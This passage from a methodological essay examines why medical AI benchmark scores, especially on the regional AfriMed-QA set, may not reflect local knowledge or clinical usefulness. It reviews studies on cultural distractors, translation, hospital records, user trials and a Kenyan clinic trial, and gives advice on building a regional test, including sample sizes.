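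A scoring guide can lack local knowledge, just as a model can. In another study that Bui and colleagues cite, a chatbot gave Indian women health advice in local languages, and the researchers graded it with the criteria of HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations. The chatbot lost marks for dietary advice suited to India because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the US, and for breastfeeding advice that left out US federal law.

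### Background details that shouldn't matter

Regional questions can also contain names, places and customs that have nothing to do with the answer. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) tested whether such details lower a model's accuracy in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*. They wrote versions of 150 MedQA questions that referred to three groups: Indigenous Canadians, Muslims from the Middle East and Southeast Asians. Some versions changed only who the patient was, some only the situation (for example, the symptoms began during evening prayer at a mosque), and some both. A clinician confirmed that the right answer stayed the same in every version.

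GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% on the original questions and an average of 86.4% when both details changed, a drop of 6.2 points. But adding a neutral sentence about the patient's arrival at the clinic also lowered its score, to 90.7%, so the cultural details themselves account for about 4.2 points of the drop, or roughly six questions out of 150. When only one detail changed, the score was barely lower than with the neutral sentence. When GPT-5.2 wrote a short explanation before answering, the drop with both details was 2.7 points. Explaining hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, which lost 5.8 points without an explanation and 5.2 with one.

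These questions all test American exam medicine, so the lost points come from distraction rather than missing local knowledge. Distraction could also produce a gap of a few points on a regional set with many local details. That explanation is doubtful for AfriMed-QA, where the questions with African place names were easier.

### The same questions in two languages

AfriMed-QA is in English, so translation can't explain its score gap. Regional phrasing is the only language difference that might lower a model's score. To test this, someone could reword a sample of the questions in American English without changing the medical content, then compare the scores.

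Language matters more for sets such as the Iranian and Peruvian exams. To measure its effect, researchers have to give a model the same questions in two languages, because two different exams also differ in topic, difficulty and style. In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) translated ten English question sets, including MedQA and a small part of AfriMed-QA, into Swedish. They excluded about 6% of the questions because of unresolved translation problems, which left 9,733.

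When models answered directly, the number of points they lost in Swedish depended mostly on their size. A model with 3 billion parameters lost 12.4 points and one with 4 billion lost 10.5, while models with 27 to 35 billion lost 3.0 to 4.1. When the models reasoned before answering, none lost more than 2.7 points. Direct answers in Swedish apparently understate how well small models can answer medical questions. Two proprietary models lost 0.3 and 1.4 points on an earlier version of the translation.

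Swedish has few speakers but plenty of text online, and many African languages have far less of it. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on MedQA and five other medical sets in twelve languages. Nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the language of the original questions. Translation errors may explain some of the gap, since a language model translated the questions and may itself be weaker in these languages. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. Even so, a hospital whose patients describe their symptoms in Yoruba should expect a drop in accuracy that AfriMed-QA's English questions can't measure.

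Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues worked in the other direction, starting from Iranian exam questions in Persian and having a model translate them into English:

| Model | Persian original | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 67.0% | 73.5% |
| Meditron3 8B | 38.7% | 50.0% |

The two strongest models did slightly better in Persian, so weak Persian is unlikely to explain their mistakes on this exam. Language clearly lowered the other three models' scores.

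The researchers also found that models answered 3 to 10% of the questions correctly only in Persian, and they conclude that these questions require Persian-specific cultural and clinical knowledge. This conclusion is too strong, because some of these results could be due to chance. A model that guesses at the same fifth of the questions in both languages would get 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or almost 4%, right only in Persian by luck. Translation mistakes would add more. To estimate how many questions require local knowledge, we would have to subtract the ones that a model gets right only in Persian for other reasons.

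At least one question seems to test local knowledge. It asks how to protect a 13-year-old against tetanus after a dog bite, and the answer marked correct is a vaccine plus ready-made antibodies. According to Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues, Iranian children usually get their last routine dose at age 6, and the Iranian protocol calls for both treatments if more than five years have passed. Western guidelines often recommend the vaccine alone, which is what the model chose when given the question in English.

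The question does not state the child's last dose or the country. An Iranian candidate can fill in both, and a model may infer from the Persian text that the child is in Iran. The English translation removes that hint. Adding "in Iran" to the translation would show whether the model lacked the knowledge or only the context.

### Language as a hint about location

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested how much the language of a question affects a model's advice. Wong gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same case in six languages. The patient was a 38-year-old with two weeks of headache, along with blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong ran each version 30 times and counted how often the model recommended going to an emergency room. In a second round, Wong added a sentence saying that the patient was in the United States.

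| Language | No location | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every language, so it apparently understood them. In English, placing the patient in Tokyo lowered the emergency rate from 30% to 7%, and placing the patient in Mumbai lowered it to 0%. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's habits.

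That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, naming the United States should have brought all six languages to about the same rate, but the rates ranged from 40% to 97%. Perhaps mentioning the US has a larger effect in a Chinese prompt than in an English one, where the model already defaulted to the US.

We also can't tell which advice was better, because the experiment had no agreed right answer. Professionals disagree about whether answers should match across languages. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the US. The anthropologists favoured adapting answers to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided.

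### Having local clinicians label the questions

The simplest way to isolate local knowledge is to identify the questions that depend on it. According to Bui and colleagues, no medical benchmark yet separates questions whose answers should be the same everywhere from those whose answers may vary. Clinicians who practise in the country could sort the questions without seeing the models' results. For each question, they could say whether a doctor who followed US guidelines would choose a different option and, if so, cite the local guideline or disease figures that make the difference. Asking them only "Does this require African expertise?" would be too vague.

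With the labels, the contribution of the local questions to the gap is

> share of local questions × (accuracy on the other questions − accuracy on the local ones)

If 20% of the questions are local, and a model gets 70% of those and 82% of the others right, the local questions lower its overall score by 0.20 × 12 = 2.4 points. This may overstate the effect of local knowledge, because the local questions could also be harder in other ways. Testing doctors who trained in the country on both kinds of question would help to check that.

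### Changing only the country

Paired questions avoid the difficulty problem, because the two versions are identical except for the country and the key. With the osteoporosis question, the possible results would be easy to interpret:

| Answer for the US patient | Answer for the German patient | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FRAX | German-speaking countries' tool | The model knows both practices |
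| FRAX | FRAX | It applies American practice everywhere, or doesn't know the German one |
| FRAX | Something else | It expects a difference but doesn't know what the difference is |

The test also needs pairs in which the answer should stay the same. Otherwise, a model that changes its answer whenever a question mentions a foreign country would look well informed.

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built at Google from differences between US and international clinical guidance. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, has US and International editions of some articles. The researchers had a model compare 82 such pairs, pick out real differences in drugs, doses or thresholds, and write a patient case for each difference. Each of the 731 resulting cases has one set of grading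 criteria for the US edition and another for the International edition. The tested models had to write a plan for the patient instead of choosing an option.

Letting Google's Gemini models search the web raised their scores by 4.2 points on the international criteria, compared with 0.8 points on the main set of US cases. The larger gain suggests that the models lacked some of the international guidance. But "international" here mostly means guidance from the UK, Europe, Oceania and the US combined, so the result is weak evidence about any one country, especially Ghana or Nigeria. Gemini models also wrote and graded the cases, as well as answering them.

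### Supplying the local guideline

If a model misses a question because it doesn't know the local guideline, giving it the guideline should fix the mistake. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models with web search still did much worse than models given the right guidance directly. They also found that short excerpts worked better than whole articles.

*Healthier LLMs* (Feldman, Harris and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 7,929 multiple-choice questions about UK public health guidance, with and without relevant passages in the prompt. Without the guidance, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 92.5%. With it, ten of eleven open models scored between 95.6% and 99.5%, including some with only about 4 billion parameters. These scores are probably close to the best this method can achieve, because a model wrote each question from a single passage of the same guidance, and supplying that passage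 nearly gives the answer away. A professor's exam question may depend on several documents, or on experience that isn't written down.

Extra text can also help a model with questions that have nothing local about them, so the test should include both kinds. In this invented example, local questions make up 20% of the set:

| | Without the guideline | With the guideline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local questions | 62% | 86% | 24 |
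| Other questions | 84% | 86% | 2 |

The guideline raises the model's score by 22 points more on the local questions than on the others. Local questions make up a fifth of the set, so missing local guidance accounts for about 4.4 points of the model's gap.

Some mistakes will remain, because models sometimes answer from what they learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it, as Bergamaschi and colleagues note. But if several strong models are given the right page of the guideline and still don't choose the keyed answer, a local clinician should check the key against that page.

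## From a test score to clinical competence

Once local clinicians have checked the answer key, a regional score gives a fair idea of how well a model answers that region's exam questions. Someone who wants to use the model in a clinic relies on a longer series of claims, and each one needs its own evidence:

| Claim about the model | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It answered these questions correctly | A reliable answer key and scoring program |
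| It would answer similar questions correctly | New questions of the same kind |
| It would do as well on exam questions from another region | A regional question set |
| It would reach the right decision from a real patient's notes | Tests on medical records |
| It would give good advice to someone who describes a problem in their own words | Studies with real users |
| Patients would be better off | Clinical trials |

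AfriMed-QA tests whether a model's exam performance carries over to another region. Its scores are very weak evidence for anything further down the table. A model with the same score on MedQA and AfriMed-QA could still be bad at finding out what is wrong with a patient.

### Checking MedQA against hospital records

The idea of construct validity comes from psychology. Nobody can measure depression directly, for example, so psychologists have to check that a depression questionnaire really measures it. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that medical benchmarks need the same checks, and that hospital records make them possible. They describe three kinds of evidence:

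| Evidence | Depression questionnaire | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion validity | Do high scores agree with a psychiatrist's diagnosis? | Does a model that gets a question right also get similar real cases right? |
| Content validity | Do the items cover all the main symptoms? | Do the questions cover the conditions and decisions that occur in practice? |
| Construct validity in the narrow sense | Do the scores track other measures of depression, and not unrelated traits? | Do the models that rank highest on the test also rank highest on real cases? |

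Psychologists now usually treat all three as evidence of construct validity in the broad sense.

Alaa and colleagues tried this on MedQA with records from a large academic medical centre. They took questions whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, and matched each one to 10 doctors' notes with the same drug or diagnosis in the treatment plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the questions and on the real cases. The last column below is calculated from their figures, and rounding could put it off by a few points:

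| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if it got the matching question right | Real cases, if it got the question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

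MedQA results seem to give some information about which conditions a model can handle. PMY MedLlama got 45% of the real cases right when it had answered the matching question correctly, and only about 9% when it hadn't. The researchers conclude that a right answer on MedQA doesn't strongly predict success on similar real cases, because accuracy after a right answer is only a little higher than accuracy on all real cases. But the overall figure includes the cases that followed a right answer, which hides much of the difference.

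MedQA scores were much less useful for choosing between models. Across the seven models, the correlation between accuracy on MedQA and on real cases was about zero. Llama 3 had the second-lowest MedQA score but did best on the real cases. Seven models are too few to be sure, and GPT-4's score of 28% is hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer on the real notes.

It's also unclear how much of the drop comes from the patients being real. The real cases had no answer options, and models also lose about 30 points on exam questions when the options are withheld. The notes were more cluttered than exam cases, with many more medical concepts in each. Compared with the hospital's records, MedQA also had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment.

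There are several practical objections to using this check routinely:

- Two patients can receive the same drug for quite different reasons, so matching by answer may pair an exam question with cases that have little in common with it. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that clinicians develop a better standard of similarity.
- The doctor's recorded decision serves as the answer key, and the doctor may have been wrong.
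- Hospitals are reluctant to share records. The proposed solution is for each hospital to run the check itself and publish only the result.
- Olatunji and colleagues note that African health systems have historically kept records on paper. A check of AfriMed-QA would have to start at clinics with electronic records, which may not be typical.

### Doctors' exam scores and patient deaths

Human doctors' licensing scores predict whether their patients survive, but only weakly. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019 for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's average USMLE score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient dying in hospital (95%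 interval: 1% to 11%), after adjusting for the patients' age and severity of illness, among other factors.

About 2.66% of the patients died. Lowering the odds by 6% brings that down to about 2.50%, or 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. A reduction of this size could save many lives across a country, but it is too small to make the score a good guide to any one doctor. All the differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the likelihood of death, and differences between hospitals accounted for 12%.

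The study comes from researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which co-owns the exam. It reuses data from an earlier study that found almost the same effect, so it isn't independent confirmation. In *Journal Club* (2024), the medical-education blogger known as the Sheriff of Sodium spends almost 45 minutes on objections to the earlier study.

Another result in the same analysis suggests that the exam doesn't measure a lot of what affects patients' survival. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of US graduates. The study estimated 6% lower odds for each standard deviation increase in a doctor's exam score, so a score would have to be about three standard deviations higher to match that difference (0.94³ = 0.83). The difference might be due to how the doctors trained abroad were selected or taught, or to something about their patients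 that the analysis didn't capture.

Even if the 6% figure is right, it describes differences between doctors who had all had supervised training, which a model lacks. Doctors with higher scores probably also tend to have other useful qualities, such as diligence and careful reading, but there is no reason to expect the same of a model. To find out whether a model's score predicts anything similar, researchers would have to compare many models' exam scores with their performance in practice. The seven-model comparison on hospital records is a small step in that direction, and it found no relationship.

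### Accuracy over a whole case

A patient's care usually takes several decisions, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If a model gets each decision right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting five in a row right is

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

To get all five right 90% of the time, it would need to be about 98% accurate on each one.

Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, measured this with 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam. Each case has two to four questions about the same patient, 473 in total, and a model passed a case only if it got all of them right. The last column is the pass rate that the researchers would expect if mistakes were independent:

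| Model | Questions right | Cases right | Cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The models did about as well on whole cases as multiplying their accuracy on each part would predict, so the lower case scores are not evidence of a separate weakness in managing a patient from start to finish. They mostly reflect the same error rate, measured in a way that is closer to what a patient would experience.

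The test also couldn't have detected such a weakness, because Cha and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation. A model's wrong diagnosis in one answer therefore couldn't affect its choice of treatment in another. In clinical practice, an early mistake can lead to others, or a patient's test results can reveal it in time.

Counting whole cases instead of single questions also makes a regional gap look larger. If each patient required three independent decisions, GPT-4o would get all three right in 68% of cases at its MedQA accuracy and 50% at its AfriMed-QA accuracy, so its gap of 9 points per question would grow to 18 points per case.

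### When the patient leaves something out

Exam questions contain all the information needed to answer them, but patients often leave out something important. A safe model should then ask for it, or at least say that its answer depends on it.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested how four recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) respond when information is missing. The study took 50 conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. Two independent clinicians then read a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One thought 52% of the replies dealt properly with the missing information, and the other thought 70% did. The same models had high accuracy on MedQA questions.

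The deletions were crude, which makes the exact figures unreliable. Of the 33 different messages that prompted those replies, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, and 14 could still be answered as they stood. But the clinicians were no more likely to accept the 28 replies where the deletion had removed clinically important information, accepting 46% and 68% of them.

The choice of judge also mattered. Four AI models that graded the same 50 replies accepted between 66% and 84% of them. A developer who relied only on AI judges would probably consider the tested models safer than clinicians do.

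Interviewing is a related skill that exams with written cases don't test. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored on average 27 points higher than the strongest medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. In ratings of the consultations, the experts scored higher for interviewing (4.25 against 3.72 for the best model), but the best models scored higher for expressed empathy and for the appropriateness of their treatment.

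### Members of the public using a model

The most direct evidence that a good exam score isn't enough comes from a randomised trial at Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios about an illness at home. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

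The models did far better alone than with people:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group chose the right level of care about as often as those with a model, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

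Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out where information was lost. The models' replies mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the user had given too little information. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Users then had trouble recognising the right suggestion, since a model typically suggested two conditions and only about a third of the suggestions were relevant. The advice was also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

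Communication explains less of the poor results on choosing the level of care. The models got this right only 56% of the time on their own, and accuracy was about 12 points lower when people worked with them. The drop for naming a condition was about 60 points.

The researchers also checked whether a benchmark could have predicted the failures. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with those models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Using GPT-4o to simulate the users didn't predict the failures much better. The simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

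The trial took place in late 2024, and current models may be better at asking follow-up questions. The participants were also reading about an imaginary illness, so they couldn't check how they felt when a model asked. Both are reasons to repeat the trial with newer models, but a higher MedQA score wouldn't justify assuming the problem has gone away.

A user with medical training may get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, and those without got 32.4%. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis and none of the others did. Medical students know which findings matter and can recognise a plausible answer, and the Oxford participants had trouble with both. But training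 doesn't always help. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

### Answers that people prefer to a clinician's

Exam scores can also make a model look less useful than it is. Models and clinicians answered AfriMed-QA's consumer queries, the questions a patient might ask. Olatunji and colleagues had people rate the answers without knowing who wrote them. Raters consistently preferred the models' answers, finding them more complete, informative and relevant. The clinicians' answers were short, and raters marked them as leaving out relevant information more than any model's.

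This doesn't mean the models gave better medical advice. The non-clinician raters judged whether an answer was relevant, helpful and suited to Africa, but not whether it was correct. Their ratings also had little relation to the models' medical knowledge. Phi-3 Mini, a small model, averaged 4.34 out of 5 for helpfulness and GPT-4o averaged 4.24, although Phi-3 Mini scored 60% on the expert questions and GPT-4o scored 79%.

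For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, 101 community health workers in Rwanda recorded questions about the kind of patients they see, and 5,609 of the questions passed a quality check. Local doctors, nurses and five models answered them. Experts then rated the answers to about 500 questions on 11 measures, including correctness, possible harm and understanding of the local context.

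All five models got higher ratings than the clinicians. Google's Gemini 2 averaged about 4.5 out of 5, 0.83 points more than the local doctors. In Kinyarwanda, the main local language, four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower but still higher than the clinicians, while the fifth, Meditron 70B, produced nothing usable. A model's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's, though the doctors' pay was probably higher than usual.

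Length seems to have helped the models here too, since the raters appeared to favour long, structured answers. The quality check also removed 1,534 of the original 7,143 questions, some because they lacked information a clinician would need. Removing these incomplete questions makes the comparison of medical knowledge fairer, but it also excludes the situations that caused so much trouble in the Oxford trial.

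Even so, the Rwandan result is a reason not to dismiss a model because of a 9-point gap on a regional exam. When a village health worker has no doctor to ask, the useful comparison is between the model's answer and no answer. A comparison with doctors would be fairer if the doctors wrote answers as long as the models', or if the experts rated only the recommended action.

### A trial in Kenyan clinics

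A trial with real patients can test whether any of this improves care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in 16 clinics of Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an assistant based on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The assistant, which was instructed to follow Kenyan guidelines, read the officer's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

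The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same problem, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

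The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the assistant group and 9% of those in the control group. If more treatments failed at that clinic for reasons unrelated to the assistant, the raw figures would make the assistant look worse than it was.

Other results were more clearly positive. Doctors who reviewed 2,000 visits found that officers with the assistant had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and similar odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Their patients spent an average of 15 cents less on antibiotics, and the model cost 4 cents per patient. The researchers found no serious harm attributable to the assistant, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

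As in Oxford, much of the good advice had no effect. Expert reviewers rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 red alerts. The officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The reviewers thought the officer's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in just 28% of cases.

GPT-4o's exam results couldn't have predicted any of this. It had almost no gap on AfriMed-QA's Kenyan questions, so a regional exam wouldn't have shown that a benefit would be hard to detect. The failure rate was also only 2%, so perfect advice could have prevented at most 20 failures per 1,000 patients. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients. Penda also audits its clinics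 regularly, and the same assistant might make a bigger difference where care is worse.

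## Building a regional test and reporting the gap

Few builders of a regional test can run a trial like the one in Kenya, with thousands of patients. An exam costs much less, and it can give useful evidence about a gap if the builder plans the comparison from the start.

Many medical benchmarks lack basic parts of this planning. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored 56 benchmarks against MedCheck, their checklist of 46 criteria. They found that 49 had no protection against contamination, 31 had no clear expert review or data audit, and 45 had no maintenance plan. A language model did the first round of scoring, and three researchers corrected it. The scoring relied on public documents, so it may have missed checks that builders ran but never published.

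As an example, suppose a medical school in Ghana wants to test models on what new doctors in district hospitals need to know.

### Deciding what the score should support

The school should first write down the claim that a score should support. It might claim that a model scoring 85% would correctly answer about 85% of new questions like those senior district doctors set for new colleagues. This claim is narrow, but someone could check it by writing more questions. Alaa and colleagues want every medical benchmark to come with explicit claims, which hospitals could test against their own records.

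If the test's builder doesn't state what claim the score is meant to support, readers will supply their own, and may take the score as evidence that a model "understands African medicine". Without a stated claim, nobody can tell whether the test has the right questions.

### Planning specialties and settings

The next step is a plan that sets the number of questions for each specialty and each setting, such as the labour ward or the outpatient clinic. Alaa and colleagues give an example of a test that covered its subject unevenly. A 1982 review compared a widely used depression questionnaire with the nine official criteria for depression at the time, and found that it covered six well and two partially, and left out agitation.

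Patient records are the best basis for the test plan, if the hospitals have them. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes an offline diagnostic assistant for African clinics, acknowledges that the probabilities for each diagnosis came from its developers' clinical knowledge and not from patient data. Olatunji and colleagues had a list of 472 conditions, symptoms and complaints common in African communities, but they describe using it only to prompt consumer queries, not to plan AfriMed-QA's exam questions. Most of the expert questions came from West Africa and paediatrics dominated the South African ones, an imbalance that is the usual sign of a test written without a plan.

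The plan should also list the resources available in each setting, because the best next step may depend on whether the hospital has a CT scanner. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in Nairobi clinics, gave its reviewers a list of local resources and of diseases that may be more common in Kenya, and question writers need the same information.

The builder also has to choose one scheme of specialty labels and apply it to every test in the comparison, or reweighting by specialty won't work. Tan and colleagues point out that the main American scheme has 24 specialties, the German one about 34 and the British one 84.

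### Writing the questions and checking the key

Clinicians who work in district hospitals should write the questions. Each question should name the country, since a model may otherwise give the American answer. Giving each question four options, as in MedQA, keeps the chance of guessing correctly the same on both tests.

At least two other clinicians should then answer every question without seeing the key. Suppose each is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the key is wrong, both clinicians will agree with it only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If the key is right, at least one will disagree with it 28% of the time. On an 800-question test, the writers would have to defend about 220 correct keys. Defending them takes a lot of time, but it also exposes ambiguous wording.

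Blind answering won't catch a mistake that all the clinicians share, such as an outdated treatment they learned at the same medical school. The writer should therefore record the source of each answer, including the guideline, its edition and its date. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a Kenyan critique of the reliance on expert opinion and the Western assumptions in OpenAI's HealthBench. The critics proposed using Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines instead but didn't test the idea.

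The date matters most in fields that change quickly. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns that fixed question banks can lose relevance in HIV medicine. When a guideline changes, the builder can use the recorded dates to find the affected questions. AfriMed-QA's expert questions come without a source, so a doubtful answer key is hard to check.

### Testing local doctors

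Doctors who practise in the country should take the finished test under the same conditions as the models. They shouldn't include the clinicians who checked the answer key, because the builder will have revised some questions to agree with those clinicians, which would inflate their scores.

*Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (Bean, Korgul and colleagues, 2023) compared models with an unusually good human baseline. About 8,000 people take each sitting of Poland's final exam for medical graduates, and results are available for every question. On 874 questions, GPT-4o scored 84.2% and the candidates averaged 82.1%. But on the 46 questions about bioethics and medical law, GPT-4o scored 74% and the candidates 84%, and the other six main models did worse than GPT-4o. Without the candidates' results, the models' lower scores might have been put down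 to harder questions. Law varies by country, so the gap may well reflect a lack of local knowledge.

The Polish examiners had withdrawn 25 of the original 1,000 questions (2.5%) as inaccurate, so even a professional national exam can contain errors before review.

Few test builders can recruit 8,000 people. If 30 doctors answer a question and 80% get it right, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A sample that size is good enough for an average across a specialty, but not for judging single questions. Working with a national exam board would help. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* made a smaller comparison, using cases from Kenya.

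### Keeping some questions private

Once the questions are online, later models may train on them. The builder should choose a random part of the test, say 300 of the 800 questions, and never publish it. If a new model does much better on the public part than on the private part, it has probably trained on the public questions. The choice has to be random because otherwise one part might be easier.

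Unless some of the questions are kept private, nobody can tell whether scores rise because models have become better at medicine or because they have seen the questions before. AfriMed-QA already has this problem. Chen, Yu and colleagues also suggest canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark a file as test material so that developers can exclude it from training. These help only if developers look for them and people who copy the questions copy the string too.

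Testing a commercial model sends the private questions to its developer. The test's builder therefore needs an agreement that the developer won't train on them, and should replace some of them every year.

### Building a control set

The final step is to build a control set that differs from the regional test only in region. For the Ghanaian test, American clinicians would write 800 new questions at the same time, using the same plan, number of options and checks. A comparison with MedQA alone would mix the effect of region with the effects of question age and difficulty.

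The two sets of questions should be about equally hard, but language models are poor at judging difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that when models rated questions from a large reading and writing exam, all of them struggled to identify the hard ones, and GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty.

Doctors' scores are a better guide, but doctors from one country will probably find their own country's questions easier. The solution is to test doctors from both countries on both sets. Each doctor should answer some questions from each set, so that an unusually strong group of volunteers raises both scores. These results are invented:

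| Test taker | New US questions | Ghanaian questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US doctors | 84% | 77% | −7 |
| Ghanaian doctors | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Model A | 90% | 84% | −6 |

The sets are about equally hard when averaged over the two groups of doctors (80% and 79.5%), so Model A's 6-point loss probably doesn't come from general difficulty. It looks more like an American doctor's loss on a Ghanaian exam. If the Ghanaian doctors had also lost 6 points, harder questions would be the better explanation.

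### How many questions?

The number depends on the smallest gap that the builder wants to detect. Power is the chance that a test will find a statistically significant gap if there really is one, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, each set needs about

> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To tell 90% from 85%:

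> 7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² = 682

So each set needs about 680 questions. Smaller gaps require many more:

| Accuracies to tell apart | Questions per set |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 87.5% | about 2,500 |

About 510 regional questions would be enough to detect the 5-point gap in a comparison with MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions. But a builder who wants a separate result for each of five countries needs about 510 questions from each one.

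A test's precision depends on the number of question writers as well as the number of questions. If the correlation between questions from the same writer is 0.02, a set from 100 writers needs about 770 questions to be as precise as 680 independent ones. A set from 20 writers, the number of professors behind AfriMed-QA's expert questions, needs about 2,080. Recruiting more writers is therefore probably a better use of money than asking the same ones for more questions.

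Google's model card for MedGemma includes a result from a test that is far too small. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 52% on 25 AfriMed-QA questions. The confidence interval is about 20 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 72%. If a model's accuracy is 90% on all of MedQA, a 25-question test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if accuracy falls to about 63%. The card states the number of questions but gives the score without an interval, in the same table as the MedQA results.

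### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A percentage score depends on how hard the questions were. Item response theory, which exam boards use for important tests, deals with this by estimating each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is

> P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

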